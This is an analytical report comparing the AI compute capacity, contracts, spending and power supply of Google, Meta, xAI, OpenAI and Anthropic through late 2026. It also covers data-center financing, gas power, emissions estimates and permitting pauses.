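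Only part of Google's fleet works on Gemini, its family of frontier models. The division at the end of 2025 looked roughly like this:

1. About half of the machine-learning capacity, or 2 million H100-equivalents, went to Google Cloud, according to Google.
2. Most of Google Cloud's customers use that capacity for their own work, but some of it runs Gemini for businesses.
3. The other 2 million served Google's internal needs. Google DeepMind, the lab that develops Gemini, shared them with systems such as those that recommend content.
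4. DeepMind's total is its share of the internal half plus the part of the cloud half that runs Gemini.

The second step is partly an inference, because Google doesn't say how much of the cloud half runs Gemini. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind and the business use of Gemini together account for slightly less than half of the fleet, or just under 2 million H100-equivalents.

So although Google had more computing than OpenAI, its lab, DeepMind, may not have. If DeepMind's share was 45 percent, it had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI, but if its share was 40 percent, it had 1.6 million, slightly less. Public information isn't precise enough to show which lab had more. No comparable figure separates search from advertising, so the internal half can't be divided further with any confidence.

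The split may have changed in 2026. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled to $31 billion, and the backlog shows that customers have ordered much more. If Google gave all its new capacity to customers, DeepMind's share of the fleet would fall. But revenue is a poor measure of how much capacity Google rents out, because some of that revenue now comes from selling TPU systems outright. Alphabet called these sales "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth" in the third quarter.

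The TPU systems that Google sells leave its fleet and don't count as its capital expenditure. They may be why Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. At Bernstein's prices, a TPU system costs about $2.5 million, so the whole increase would equal about 4,300 systems, or a third of a gigawatt. This is an upper limit because the inventory surely contains other products.

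Google also buys capacity from other companies. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that a deal with Google helped to lift SpaceX's AI revenue. Google has the most AI compute in the world, but it seems to need more than it can install itself. Gemini may not need all the extra machines, though, because Google also rents capacity to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

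### Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion sites

Meta's best-known AI sites are Prometheus, near Columbus, Ohio, and Hyperion, in rural Louisiana. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Prometheus, planned at about 1 gigawatt, would come online in 2026 and that Hyperion could grow to 5 gigawatts over several years.

At full size, Hyperion would draw about as much electricity as 4 million American homes. The utility Entergy planned to supply up to 3 gigawatts by December 2028, but only if it finished a substation, several transmission lines and new power plants in time. Hyperion would need another source of electricity to get beyond 60 percent of its full size by then.

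Meta owns only a small part of the Hyperion buildings. In October 2025 it set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, whose funds own 80 percent. Meta kept 20 percent. The financing works like this:

1. The venture pays about $27 billion for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.
2. Blue Owl's side raised most of its money by selling bonds. They paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds, and the rating agency S&P gave them an A+.
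3. Meta leases the finished buildings for an initial four years, with options to extend, and provides the servers itself.
4. If Meta leaves and the buildings have lost value, it may have to cover part of the loss, up to a limit. This guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation.

Meta can therefore leave much sooner than a tenant with a 20-year lease, but it takes on some of the risk that nobody else will want the buildings. The bondholders probably accepted the short lease because of that guarantee.

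The $27 billion pays for less than half of the site. Epoch AI estimates that construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the money would cover buildings for about 2.3 gigawatts. Servers and network equipment for that capacity would cost Meta about another $59 billion.

This arrangement makes Hyperion look smaller in Meta's accounts. Most of the $27 billion stays out of Meta's capital expenditure because Blue Owl's side pays it. Meta's lease total probably includes only the first four years of rent, although Meta may well stay much longer. A 20-year lease on the same buildings would add about five times as much to Meta's reported obligations.

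### How much Meta's own models get

Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. In mid-2025, Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommending posts and ads, according to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI.

Epoch AI thinks Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier lab, probably had less compute than OpenAI, even though Zuckerberg had promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" and Meta shifted toward frontier AI late in the year. Half of Meta's chips would be about 1.15 million H100-equivalents. To match OpenAI's 1.7 million, Meta would have had to give the lab about three quarters of its chips.

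Meta has since become a large renter, so its own fleet is a less useful guide to how much computing it has. It began signing big cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025. In its March filing, Meta said its non-cancelable contracts were mostly for cloud capacity from other companies and for its own servers, networks, data centers and consumer hardware. Those contracts totaled $454.5 billion in September. If half of that was for cloud capacity, Meta had promised cloud providers about $227 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI has promised Microsoft.

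Meta owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented well before it released a model it considered to be at the frontier. When it announced its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg on "launching Muse and Muse Wonder, our first frontier model".

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in about six weeks, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Meta also found in offline tests that its Muse models could process content at lower cost, but this doesn't yet show savings on the live services.

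It is harder to tell whether the frontier models earn money. Meta's revenue rose 26 percent from a year earlier, but online shops contributed the most to its advertising growth. Better recommendations, which also run on Meta's AI chips, may have helped. Costs rose 68 percent in the same period, partly because of legal settlements, so the increase doesn't measure what Meta spent on AI.

### What SpaceX keeps for Grok

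xAI's two main sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. xAI may also have used smaller data centers in Portland and Georgia, which would bring its total to 600,000 to 700,000. It needed them to train and run Grok, its family of models.

The sites have grown quickly since then and together now have about 1.25 gigawatts. SpaceX is aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. With the same mix of chips, that would take about 1.2 gigawatts.

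But Anthropic now leases all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The companies haven't published how many chips SpaceX keeps, but the fees allow a rough estimate:

1. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and Colossus 2 about 1.11 million, or 1.41 million in all.
2. The original fee of $1.25 billion a month covered at least the 300,000 at Colossus 1. Anthropic therefore paid no more than about $4,200 a month for each.
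3. At that price, the full fee of about $3.1 billion a month would cover at least 740,000.
4. That leaves at most about 670,000 for Grok, Cursor and SpaceX's other customers.

On this estimate, xAI will have about as much computing capacity at the end of 2026 as it had a year earlier, even though its sites have more than doubled in size. The remaining chips would draw about 570 megawatts if they were all at Colossus 2. Any capacity that SpaceX rents to Google would leave xAI with even less.

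The price is the weakest part of the calculation. GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30 percent in 2026 when Epoch AI published its estimates in May. If Anthropic pays a 30 percent higher price for the capacity it added after the first deal, it gets about 640,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves about 770,000 for SpaceX. If Colossus 2 reaches 1.4 million and Anthropic's share doesn't grow, SpaceX would keep roughly a million.

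SpaceX said in its prospectus that it has "sufficient capacity to provide compute" for its own AI models, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* (2026). Elon Musk also said the company didn't need all of its capacity. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to present the spare machines as an opportunity. It also made the prospectus statement in May, when the maximum value of Anthropic's lease was less than half what it is now.

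Judging by revenue, renting out computers appears to have become the larger business. The AI segment's revenue rose from $813 million to $7.56 billion in a year, and Anthropic apparently paid almost $5.0 billion of that. Advertising brought in another $538 million. That leaves about $2 billion from Grok, Cursor and all the other cloud customers. Once Anthropic pays the full monthly fee, it will owe $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the whole segment's third-quarter revenue.

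SpaceX is preparing more computing capacity for outside customers because of new cloud agreements, according to an EconoTimes report on its latest filing. Some of the $16.4 billion it spent in the third quarter will therefore go to machines that Grok won't use. SpaceX can still end Anthropic's lease early. If it gave notice as soon as possible, xAI could have most of Colossus back by the end of May 2027.

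## How do the five companies rank when measured the same way?

OpenAI has more computing capacity than Anthropic on every measure applied the same way to both. Anthropic's figures are mostly 60 to 75 percent of OpenAI's, although the two may owe similar amounts by the end of 2030. Google as a whole has the most capacity, but its frontier lab probably had slightly less than OpenAI at the end of 2025. xAI uses the least of the five.

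In the table, "filed" figures come from a company's securities filings, "announced" figures from its public statements, and "reported" figures from press accounts of deals or private documents. "Estimated" figures are calculations. An empty cell means there is no reliable figure on the same basis.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running for frontier AI, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW, estimated | 1.9 GW, announced | 1.7 GW, estimated | 1.1 GW, estimated | 0.7 GW, estimated |
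| Running for frontier AI, late 2026 | 3–5 GW, estimated | 5–6 GW, estimated | | | 0.6 GW, estimated |
| Contracted capacity | 16–17 GW, reported | At least 18 GW, estimated | | | |
| Capacity planned for 2030 | | 30 GW, reported | | | |
| Compute spending in 2026 | About $30 billion, estimated | $50 billion, announced | $195–205 billion, announced | $135–145 billion, announced | $16.4 billion in the third quarter alone, filed |
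| Payments due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion, filed | $614 billion, estimated | | | |

The spending row is the least comparable because the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly rent, while those for the other three are capital expenditure. Converting the money to gigawatts narrows the gap. Google's spending would pay for about 5 gigawatts and Meta's for about 3.5, while OpenAI probably added 3 to 4 gigawatts during 2026. Google spent four times as much as OpenAI for perhaps 1.2 to 1.6 times as much new capacity. If Google DeepMind gets 40 percent of Google's new capacity, matching its share at the end of 2025, it gains only about 2 gigawatts.

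### Signed contracts and plans

Anthropic has signed agreements for 14.8 gigawatts, while OpenAI wants to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Press comparisons often set the signed total against the target, which makes Anthropic seem to have half as much as OpenAI. Parekh made this comparison in September 2026, and 龙 did the same in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*.

OpenAI was still far from securing all 30 gigawatts when it gave investors that number. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's April memo described just over 8 gigawatts as identified. A source told Kim that the company had "line of sight" on another 14. That left about 8 gigawatts unaccounted for.

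Comparing contracts with contracts gives a different ratio:

1. Anthropic had secured 1 to 2 gigawatts before the count began, which brings its total to 15.8–16.8.
2. OpenAI's contracts add up to 18.4 gigawatts, leaving out chip deals and Microsoft.
3. Microsoft's contract probably adds 4 to 6 gigawatts, for a total of 22.4–24.4.
4. Anthropic therefore has about 65 to 75 percent as much contracted capacity as OpenAI.

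Even this comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because its count probably includes up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, while OpenAI's leaves out such deals. Without the AMD chips, the range is 57 to 66 percent.

Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction, projects that Anthropic will pass 15 gigawatts in 2028, according to Parekh. That is two years before OpenAI's target date of 2030. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an example. Growing at a constant percentage rate from 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 30 at the end of 2030 would give OpenAI about 16 at the end of 2028, nearly the same as Anthropic. Both projections assume that suppliers deliver on time.

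### Ten years of payments and five

Comparing $517 billion with $750 billion has a similar problem, because Anthropic's contracts run for roughly ten years, while OpenAI's forecast stops at the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the totals come to about $52 billion a year for Anthropic and $150 billion for OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's figure from 69 to 34 percent of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's payments aren't equal each year, so an even spread understates what it owes through 2030. Its filings show that half of even the larger total, which runs to 2045, is due before the end of 2030.

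Comparing totals that cover different periods can also put Anthropic first. In November Parekh compared $895 billion in commitments for Anthropic with the same $750 billion for OpenAI, which put Anthropic 19 percent ahead. OpenAI had been 45 percent ahead in September. Most of the change came from using a broader Anthropic total that includes payments into the 2040s.

The $451.6 billion that Anthropic owes before the end of 2030 is more comparable to OpenAI's $750 billion forecast, and is about 60 percent of it. The two figures still differ in three ways, and correcting for any of them raises that percentage.

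First, Anthropic's figure begins in October 2026, while OpenAI's presumably covers all of 2026. Adding the roughly $19 billion Anthropic spent on compute from January to September raises its share to 63 percent.

OpenAI's forecast also includes capacity it hasn't signed for, while Anthropic's figure covers only signed contracts. Bernstein's $614 billion estimate for OpenAI's known deals is therefore a better match than the forecast, and Anthropic's figure is 74 percent of that estimate. Anthropic also signs cautiously. EconoTimes reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, plans around growth near the 10th percentile, which the company expects to beat nine times out of ten.

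Anthropic's figure leaves out another $150–175 billion for contracts with no fixed price. If these payments were spread evenly over 2028 to 2031, as an earlier estimate for TPU capacity suggests, about $113–131 billion would be due by the end of 2030.

| What the comparison uses | Anthropic, $ billion | OpenAI, $ billion | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September press totals | 517 | 750 | 69% |
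| November press totals | 895 | 750 | 119% |
| Anthropic's payments due by 2030, OpenAI's forecast | 451.6 | 750 | 60% |
| The same, with Anthropic's spending since January 2026 | 471 | 750 | 63% |
| Anthropic's payments due by 2030, Bernstein's estimate for OpenAI | 451.6 | 614 | 74% |
| The same, with Anthropic's contracts that have no fixed price | 564–583 | 614 | 92–95% |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison, since Bernstein has to estimate prices for OpenAI's deals too. It is also the least certain, because it depends on when Anthropic's unpriced contracts fall due, and OpenAI may have deals that Bernstein doesn't know about. Some of Anthropic's payments are also conditional, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of OpenAI's are.

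### Machines that appear in two companies' totals

When one of the five companies rents machines to another, both may include them in their totals. For example, the $121.3 billion minimum that Anthropic owes Google is presumably also in Alphabet's revenue backlog, and Alphabet may include the cost of the machines it rents to Anthropic in its purchase commitments or capital expenditure.

SpaceX's Colossus sites have about 1.25 gigawatts of capacity, and judging by the lease fees, Anthropic will use nearly 0.7 gigawatts of it. Listing all of the capacity under xAI and the rented part under Anthropic would count the rented part twice, which would raise the total to more than 1.9 gigawatts and make xAI look about twice as large as it is.

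A single building can appear in even more totals. Hut 8's River Bend project in Louisiana has 245 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Hut 8 develops the site, Fluidstack leases it, Google backs Fluidstack's rent, and Anthropic uses the capacity. Each of the four could reasonably report the same 245 megawatts, as a property, a lease, a guarantee or computing capacity. Parekh lists what seems to be the same campus at 330 megawatts, which makes it look 35 percent larger because that figure measures site power rather than IT power.

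The simplest way to avoid double counting is to list capacity once, under the company whose models use it. At the end of 2025, Google's and Meta's whole fleets, together with the chips used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, came to about 9.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be 61 percent of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. Counting only the chips the five companies used for frontier AI gives 6.1 million, or 38 percent. Most of the difference is chips that Google and Meta use for other purposes, and some is capacity that Google rents to other labs.

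### Outside estimates of what is running

OpenAI is the only one of these labs that has published its computing capacity over time. Estimates for the others rely on leaks, spending and what outsiders can learn about data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, combines such evidence to estimate how much computing each lab used in December 2025. Epoch AI considers there to be a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies within the range in the last column:

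| Lab | H100-equivalents, million | 90% range, million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The gigawatts for Google, Meta and xAI in the first row of the five-company table come from these estimates, converted at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. The estimate of 1.58 million for DeepMind is lower than Epoch AI's earlier guess of slightly under 2 million. DeepMind's range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips.

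Epoch AI derives OpenAI's chip total from the 1.9 gigawatts the company disclosed, using the power needs of Nvidia's systems and an assumed mix of older and newer GPUs. In May, Epoch AI checked the total against the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 and got a similar result. The estimate assumes that the 1.9 gigawatts are IT power. If OpenAI meant site power, the total could be as much as 30 percent lower, at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which would match Anthropic's.

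The 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic comes from the April memo in which OpenAI told investors how far ahead it was. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, but other evidence doesn't suggest a much higher number. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic's Indiana campus had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the company was renting many more chips elsewhere.

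These totals leave out the machines cloud providers use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them would add roughly 25 percent to each lab's total, bringing OpenAI to about 2.2 million and Anthropic to about 1.5 million. Epoch AI's May estimate for DeepMind already included the chips that run Gemini for Google's cloud customers. If the September estimate does too, OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is larger than the table shows.

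Estimates for the end of 2026 disagree about Anthropic:

| Who made the estimate | When | Anthropic | OpenAI | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2026 | 3–4 GW | Not given | Not published |
| Third parties quoted by Epoch AI | May 2026 | 5–6 GW | 5–6 GW | Not given |
| Measured AI | October 2026 | 5 GW | Not given | Projection; details not given |

OpenAI wrote its memo before Anthropic signed the Amazon and SpaceX deals, so its estimate could be out of date. Spending provides a rough check on all three. For OpenAI, it supports the forecast of 5 to 6 gigawatts:

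1. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, an average of about 1.25.
2. It spent $16 billion that year, or $12.8 billion per gigawatt.
3. At that price, the $50 billion planned for 2026 pays for an average of 3.9 gigawatts.
4. If capacity started the year at 1.9 gigawatts and grew steadily, it would end the year at 5.9.

The same check gives a lower figure for Anthropic. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

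1. Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the first quarter, when it had at least 1.4 gigawatts. That works out to no more than $8.6 billion per gigawatt per year.
2. In the third quarter, about $5 billion went on short-term capacity, nearly all of it from SpaceX. At SpaceX's original price, that would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts.
3. At the first-quarter price, the other $5 billion or so would pay for about 2.3 gigawatts.
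4. Anthropic therefore had an average of about 2.7 gigawatts during the quarter.

To reach 5 gigawatts by the end of December, Anthropic would have to nearly double that average within a few months. OpenAI's estimate of 3 to 4 gigawatts looks more likely, even though OpenAI is a rival. The calculation would be too low if Anthropic's newest chips cost much less per gigawatt than its older ones.

Anthropic's compute spending may catch up with OpenAI's in a little over a year if both keep growing at their current rates, about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was equivalent to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's was equivalent to about $55 billion, assuming it spends $50 billion in 2026 and grows at the threefold rate throughout the year. However, the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes for the twelve months after September 2026 implies slower growth,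 unless it rents more compute at short notice.

### What a tracker of contracts can rank

AIStockWire keeps a running total of signed compute contracts. In November 2026 it listed $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, or 92 percent as much. Together the two companies made up 89 percent of the tracker's $1.57 trillion total.

The tracker's main weakness is that it counts "up to" amounts in full. Anthropic's SpaceX lease is worth up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic could avoid about $100 billion of that by giving notice as early as possible. If the tracker includes the maximum, counting only the firm part would lower Anthropic's total to about $570 billion, or 78 percent of OpenAI's. That reduction is larger than the $59 billion gap the tracker shows between the two companies.

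The tracker is even less suited to ranking the other companies, because it lists only publicly known deals and so favors companies whose deals get publicity. It puts Meta at $65.2 billion, while Meta's own filing lists $454.5 billion of non-cancelable contracts, seven times as much. Even if only half of that were for cloud capacity, the tracker would be missing more than two thirds of Meta's cloud commitments.

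AIStockWire also reports a figure from Anthropic's November filing that allows a fairer comparison with Google and Meta. As of 30 September 2026, Anthropic had signed an estimated $451.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. (The similarity to the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 is a coincidence.) Meta had $355.7 billion of such leases on the same date, and Google had $130.5 billion. Anthropic's figure probably includes chip leases, whereas the other two are for data centers and energy equipment.

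### Which rankings hold

| Measure | Order, largest first |
|---|---|
| AI chips in the whole company, end of 2025 | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| AI chips used for frontier AI, end of 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI |
| Rent or capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Google ($51.4 billion), Meta ($34.9 billion), xAI ($16.4 billion), OpenAI (about $14 billion), Anthropic (nearly $10 billion) |
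| Leases not yet started, 30 September 2026 | Anthropic ($451.2 billion), Meta ($355.7 billion), Google ($130.5 billion) |
| All known obligations, autumn 2026 | OpenAI (about $1,160 billion), Google ($1,055 billion), Anthropic ($901 billion), Meta ($810 billion) |

OpenAI ranks ahead of Anthropic on every measure for which both have a figure. Its lead is narrowest in payments due by 2030, where uncertainty about prices could eliminate it. OpenAI doesn't publish a total for leases, but its agreements with SB Energy, worth roughly $430 billion by the developer's estimate, would put it close to Anthropic on that measure too.

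Google is ahead of Meta on every measure except leases, and it leases less partly because it owns more of its buildings. Its lead in chips used for frontier AI is less certain, since Epoch AI's ranges for the two labs overlap widely.

xAI is last in the computing it uses for its own models. In Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all clearly ahead of it, because even the bottom of each one's range is above the top of xAI's. Meta's range overlaps slightly with xAI's. xAI comes third in spending only because SpaceX is buying machines, some of which it rents to others.

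Which company ranks first depends on the measure. Google leads in chips owned and money spent, but OpenAI probably led in chips used for frontier AI, though its lead was well within the estimates' margin of error. Meta as a whole had more chips than either OpenAI or Anthropic, but its lab probably had fewer. Anthropic's rank varies the most, from last in quarterly spending to first in leases that haven't started, because much of the capacity it has signed for isn't available yet.

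## Can the power, chips and buildings arrive on time?

Some of the power, chips and buildings will probably arrive late. Sites that already had electricity have mostly delivered, but much of the capacity due from 2028 on needs power plants, power lines or permits that don't exist yet. Getting electricity is usually the slowest step. OpenAI has the most capacity planned at sites that haven't been built.

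### From signature to running machines

Connecting a data center to the US grid can take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center projects. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports that the wait can last up to a decade because planners first study which new lines and transformers each project would need. An on-site power plant speeds up a project by three to five years, according to Data Center Frontier's *BYOP Moves to the Center of Data Center Strategy* (BYOP stands for "bring your own power").

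| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finding land with power and a building | Often two or three years | Nvidia's Jensen Huang |
| Connecting to the grid | Up to seven to ten years | Cleanview, Newsroom America |
| Building, from empty land to operation | Under two years for the largest sites | Epoch AI |
| Getting chips | Varies; scarce until at least about the end of 2027 | Nvidia |
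| Installing and starting chips | About three months | Epoch AI's assumption |

These steps overlap, so the slowest one sets the opening date. With a seven-year wait for a grid connection, a finished building could stand unused for five years. An on-site power plant would cut the wait for power to between two and four years, which is still at least as long as construction takes. But seven years is an upper limit, and a site near existing lines can start much sooner, which is why OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts of its Ohio campus in 2028.

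Contracts signed in 2026 show how much the wait varies:

| Contract | Signed | First capacity due | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SpaceX, Colossus 1 | May | The same month | Less than a month |
| OpenAI and TensorWave | November | Early to mid-2027 | Two to eight months |
| Anthropic and Nscale | Late August | Late 2027 | A little over a year |
| OpenAI and SB Energy, Ohio | August | 2028, with the last phase in 2032 | About two years, and six for the last phase |

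### Why developers turn to gas

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at US data centers, with a total capacity of over 115 gigawatts. Newsroom America reports that 15.8 gigawatts were under construction and only 4.9, about 4 percent of the total, were operating. The economist Meredith Fowlie's *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (2026) gives about 2 gigawatts in operation. Both figures come from Cleanview, but Fowlie's is for off-grid power, so it may leave out plants at data centers that also have a grid connection.

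The grid still supplies most of the electricity for AI. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) repeats a forecast that AI in the United States would need over 28 gigawatts by 2026. On-site gas would cover less than a fifth of that.

Gas plants usually cost more than a grid connection, but they can pay for themselves quickly. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10–12 billion per gigawatt per year. Anthropic reportedly bought 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, or $2 billion per gigawatt. A little over two months of revenue would cover that price, so the generators could be worth buying even if they let a data center open only a few months sooner. With fuel and other running costs, the money would take longer to recover.

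*Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas* (Collins, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors about its reliance on gas in its prospectus. The company warned that competition for power is "intense" and could raise gas prices. Higher gas prices would matter more for Anthropic because it has agreed to pay for fuel at some sites with no upper limit.

Cleaner power will mostly arrive too late to supply the computing capacity due in the next two years. According to NAM, a manufacturers' association, most of the renewable power that data center developers are discussing won't be available until 2028 or later, and nuclear power could take longer. Microsoft, which rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in 2024 to buy power for 20 years from an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner planned to restart it by 2028.

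### How the other four get their power

xAI started using gas turbines in Memphis in 2024, when on-site power was still rare. It has used dozens of them, some without permits, and legal disputes over them continue. OpenAI's partners later took the same approach. OODA Loop reported in 2025 that gas generation was under construction for Stargate in West Texas. In New Mexico, Oracle will power Project Jupiter, another Stargate site, with fuel cells from Bloom Energy. These typically make electricity from gas without burning it.

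Google has promised to pay for all the electricity and related grid upgrades for a planned $17 billion data center in Wyoming, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026).

| Company | Site | Main power arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Memphis, Tennessee | Gas turbines on site |
| xAI | Mississippi | Dedicated power plant |
| OpenAI | West Texas | Gas generation, under construction in 2025 |
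| OpenAI | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Fuel cells bought by Oracle |
| OpenAI | Pike County, Ohio | Mostly existing lines for 0.8 GW, new power plants for 7.2 GW |
| Meta | Hyperion, Louisiana | Up to 3 GW from the utility Entergy, partly from new plants |
| Meta | El Paso, Texas | Dedicated power plant |
| Google | Wyoming | Electricity and grid upgrades at Google's expense |

In *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, OpenAI also says it wants future campuses to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. A campus can do this by slowing its computing or switching to batteries or generators. Utilities build for the hours of highest demand, so a campus that cuts back in those hours may need fewer new power plants and could get connected sooner.

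### The estimate of 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide

The most detailed public study of one lab's electricity is Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic's US sites will cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2028, with 32 million as the middle case. The group also works with Earthjustice, an environmental law organization. It reached its estimate in four steps:

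1. It gathered Anthropic's known contracts from filings, partners' announcements and press reports, for a total of about 15 gigawatts.
2. It matched 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that to particular sites in the United States.
3. For each site, it worked out which plants would supply the extra electricity. These could be gas generators on the site, new gas plants on the grid or existing plants that would run more often.
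4. It calculated emissions for a range of average power use, since cooling needs and idle time are uncertain.

The study finds that 87 percent of the electricity would come from gas and 11 percent from coal. About 2.5 gigawatts would come from on-site gas plants. Four fifths of that capacity consists of simple turbines and engines, which pollute more per unit of electricity than modern gas plants.

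The third step keeps renewables out of the result. Wind and solar farms already sell nearly all the power they can produce, so when a new data center joins the grid, gas and coal plants supply the extra electricity. A company gets credit for renewables only if it pays for new ones, and Better Data Center Project found that Anthropic had done so only in Norway and Canada. This method is a sensible way to estimate what a new data center adds, but it gives a higher figure than the average mix of power would. At the US average, the same electricity would cause about 23 million tonnes of emissions.

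The middle case also assumes that nearly everything opens on time. At the study's emission rates, 32 million tonnes means an average draw of about 7.6 gigawatts over 2028. That is 80 percent of the 9.6 gigawatts, and 80 percent is the top of the usual range for data centers. Anthropic probably has 3 to 5 gigawatts today, so any site that opened late would lower the total. On the other hand, the study leaves out at least 5 gigawatts of contracts that could not be matched to sites.

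According to the study, Anthropic's emissions could exceed the combined 2025 emissions from electricity use of Google, Microsoft and Meta. That total was 32.9 million tonnes, slightly above the study's middle case. The comparison is also uneven because the three companies' figures use the average power mix and cover a past year. The comparison with California is closer, as the state's power plants emitted a total of 31.1 million tonnes in 2024.

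Anthropic doesn't deny that it relies on gas. It says gas is available quickly and can follow demand, and that it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power (Cornelißen, 2026, *Anthropics KI-Strom kommt 2028 fast nur aus Gas*). The article also cites a June report by the news site Heatmap that Anthropic was the only large lab without a clean power contract.

Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) ranks Anthropic's air pollution above that of xAI and SpaceX. But Anthropic rents much of Colossus from SpaceX, so the ranking depends partly on which company is held responsible for the turbines there.

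### Turbines, accelerators and memory

Developers can't get enough large gas turbines, so they use mobile generators mounted on trucks and turbines designed for aircraft or ships, according to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*. By Cleanview's count, Caterpillar, which makes smaller engines and turbines, has a third of the market, with more than 8.8 gigawatts permitted, and Bloom Energy has 14 percent. The shortage probably helps explain why so much of Anthropic's on-site power comes from less efficient machines.

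The clearest sign that accelerators are scarce is that GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. A lab may have a building and electricity but too few chips. Anthropic faces this risk with AMD because the two companies still have to agree on price, financing and capacity.

Memory affects budgets as well as schedules. Meta raised its 2026 spending plan in April mainly because of higher component prices. Bernstein has since lowered its forecast of memory prices, so the pressure on budgets may be easing.

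### Votes, moratoriums and permits

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In an exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Democrats who had campaigned against the construction boom won the governors' races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. According to Goldman Sachs, the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45 percent of planned US capacity.

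Texas had already slowed down under its Republican governor, Greg Abbott:

- On 3 August, Abbott paused new data center connections to the state's main grid until its operator, ERCOT, had audited the waiting projects. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, describes the size of the queue.
- On 21 September, Abbott told the environmental regulator to suspend all data center permits until the audit was finished, according to Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026).
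- By 18 November, the regulator was reviewing permits again, as Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, reports. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

Most of the 474 gigawatts will never become data centers. The total is more than four times the roughly 100 gigawatts projected for all US data centers in 2030. An audit that removed speculative requests could therefore help serious projects, but it could also delay them. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion. That estimate is at most $0.3 billion per gigawatt, so it can't include much of the revenue lost while a site waits.

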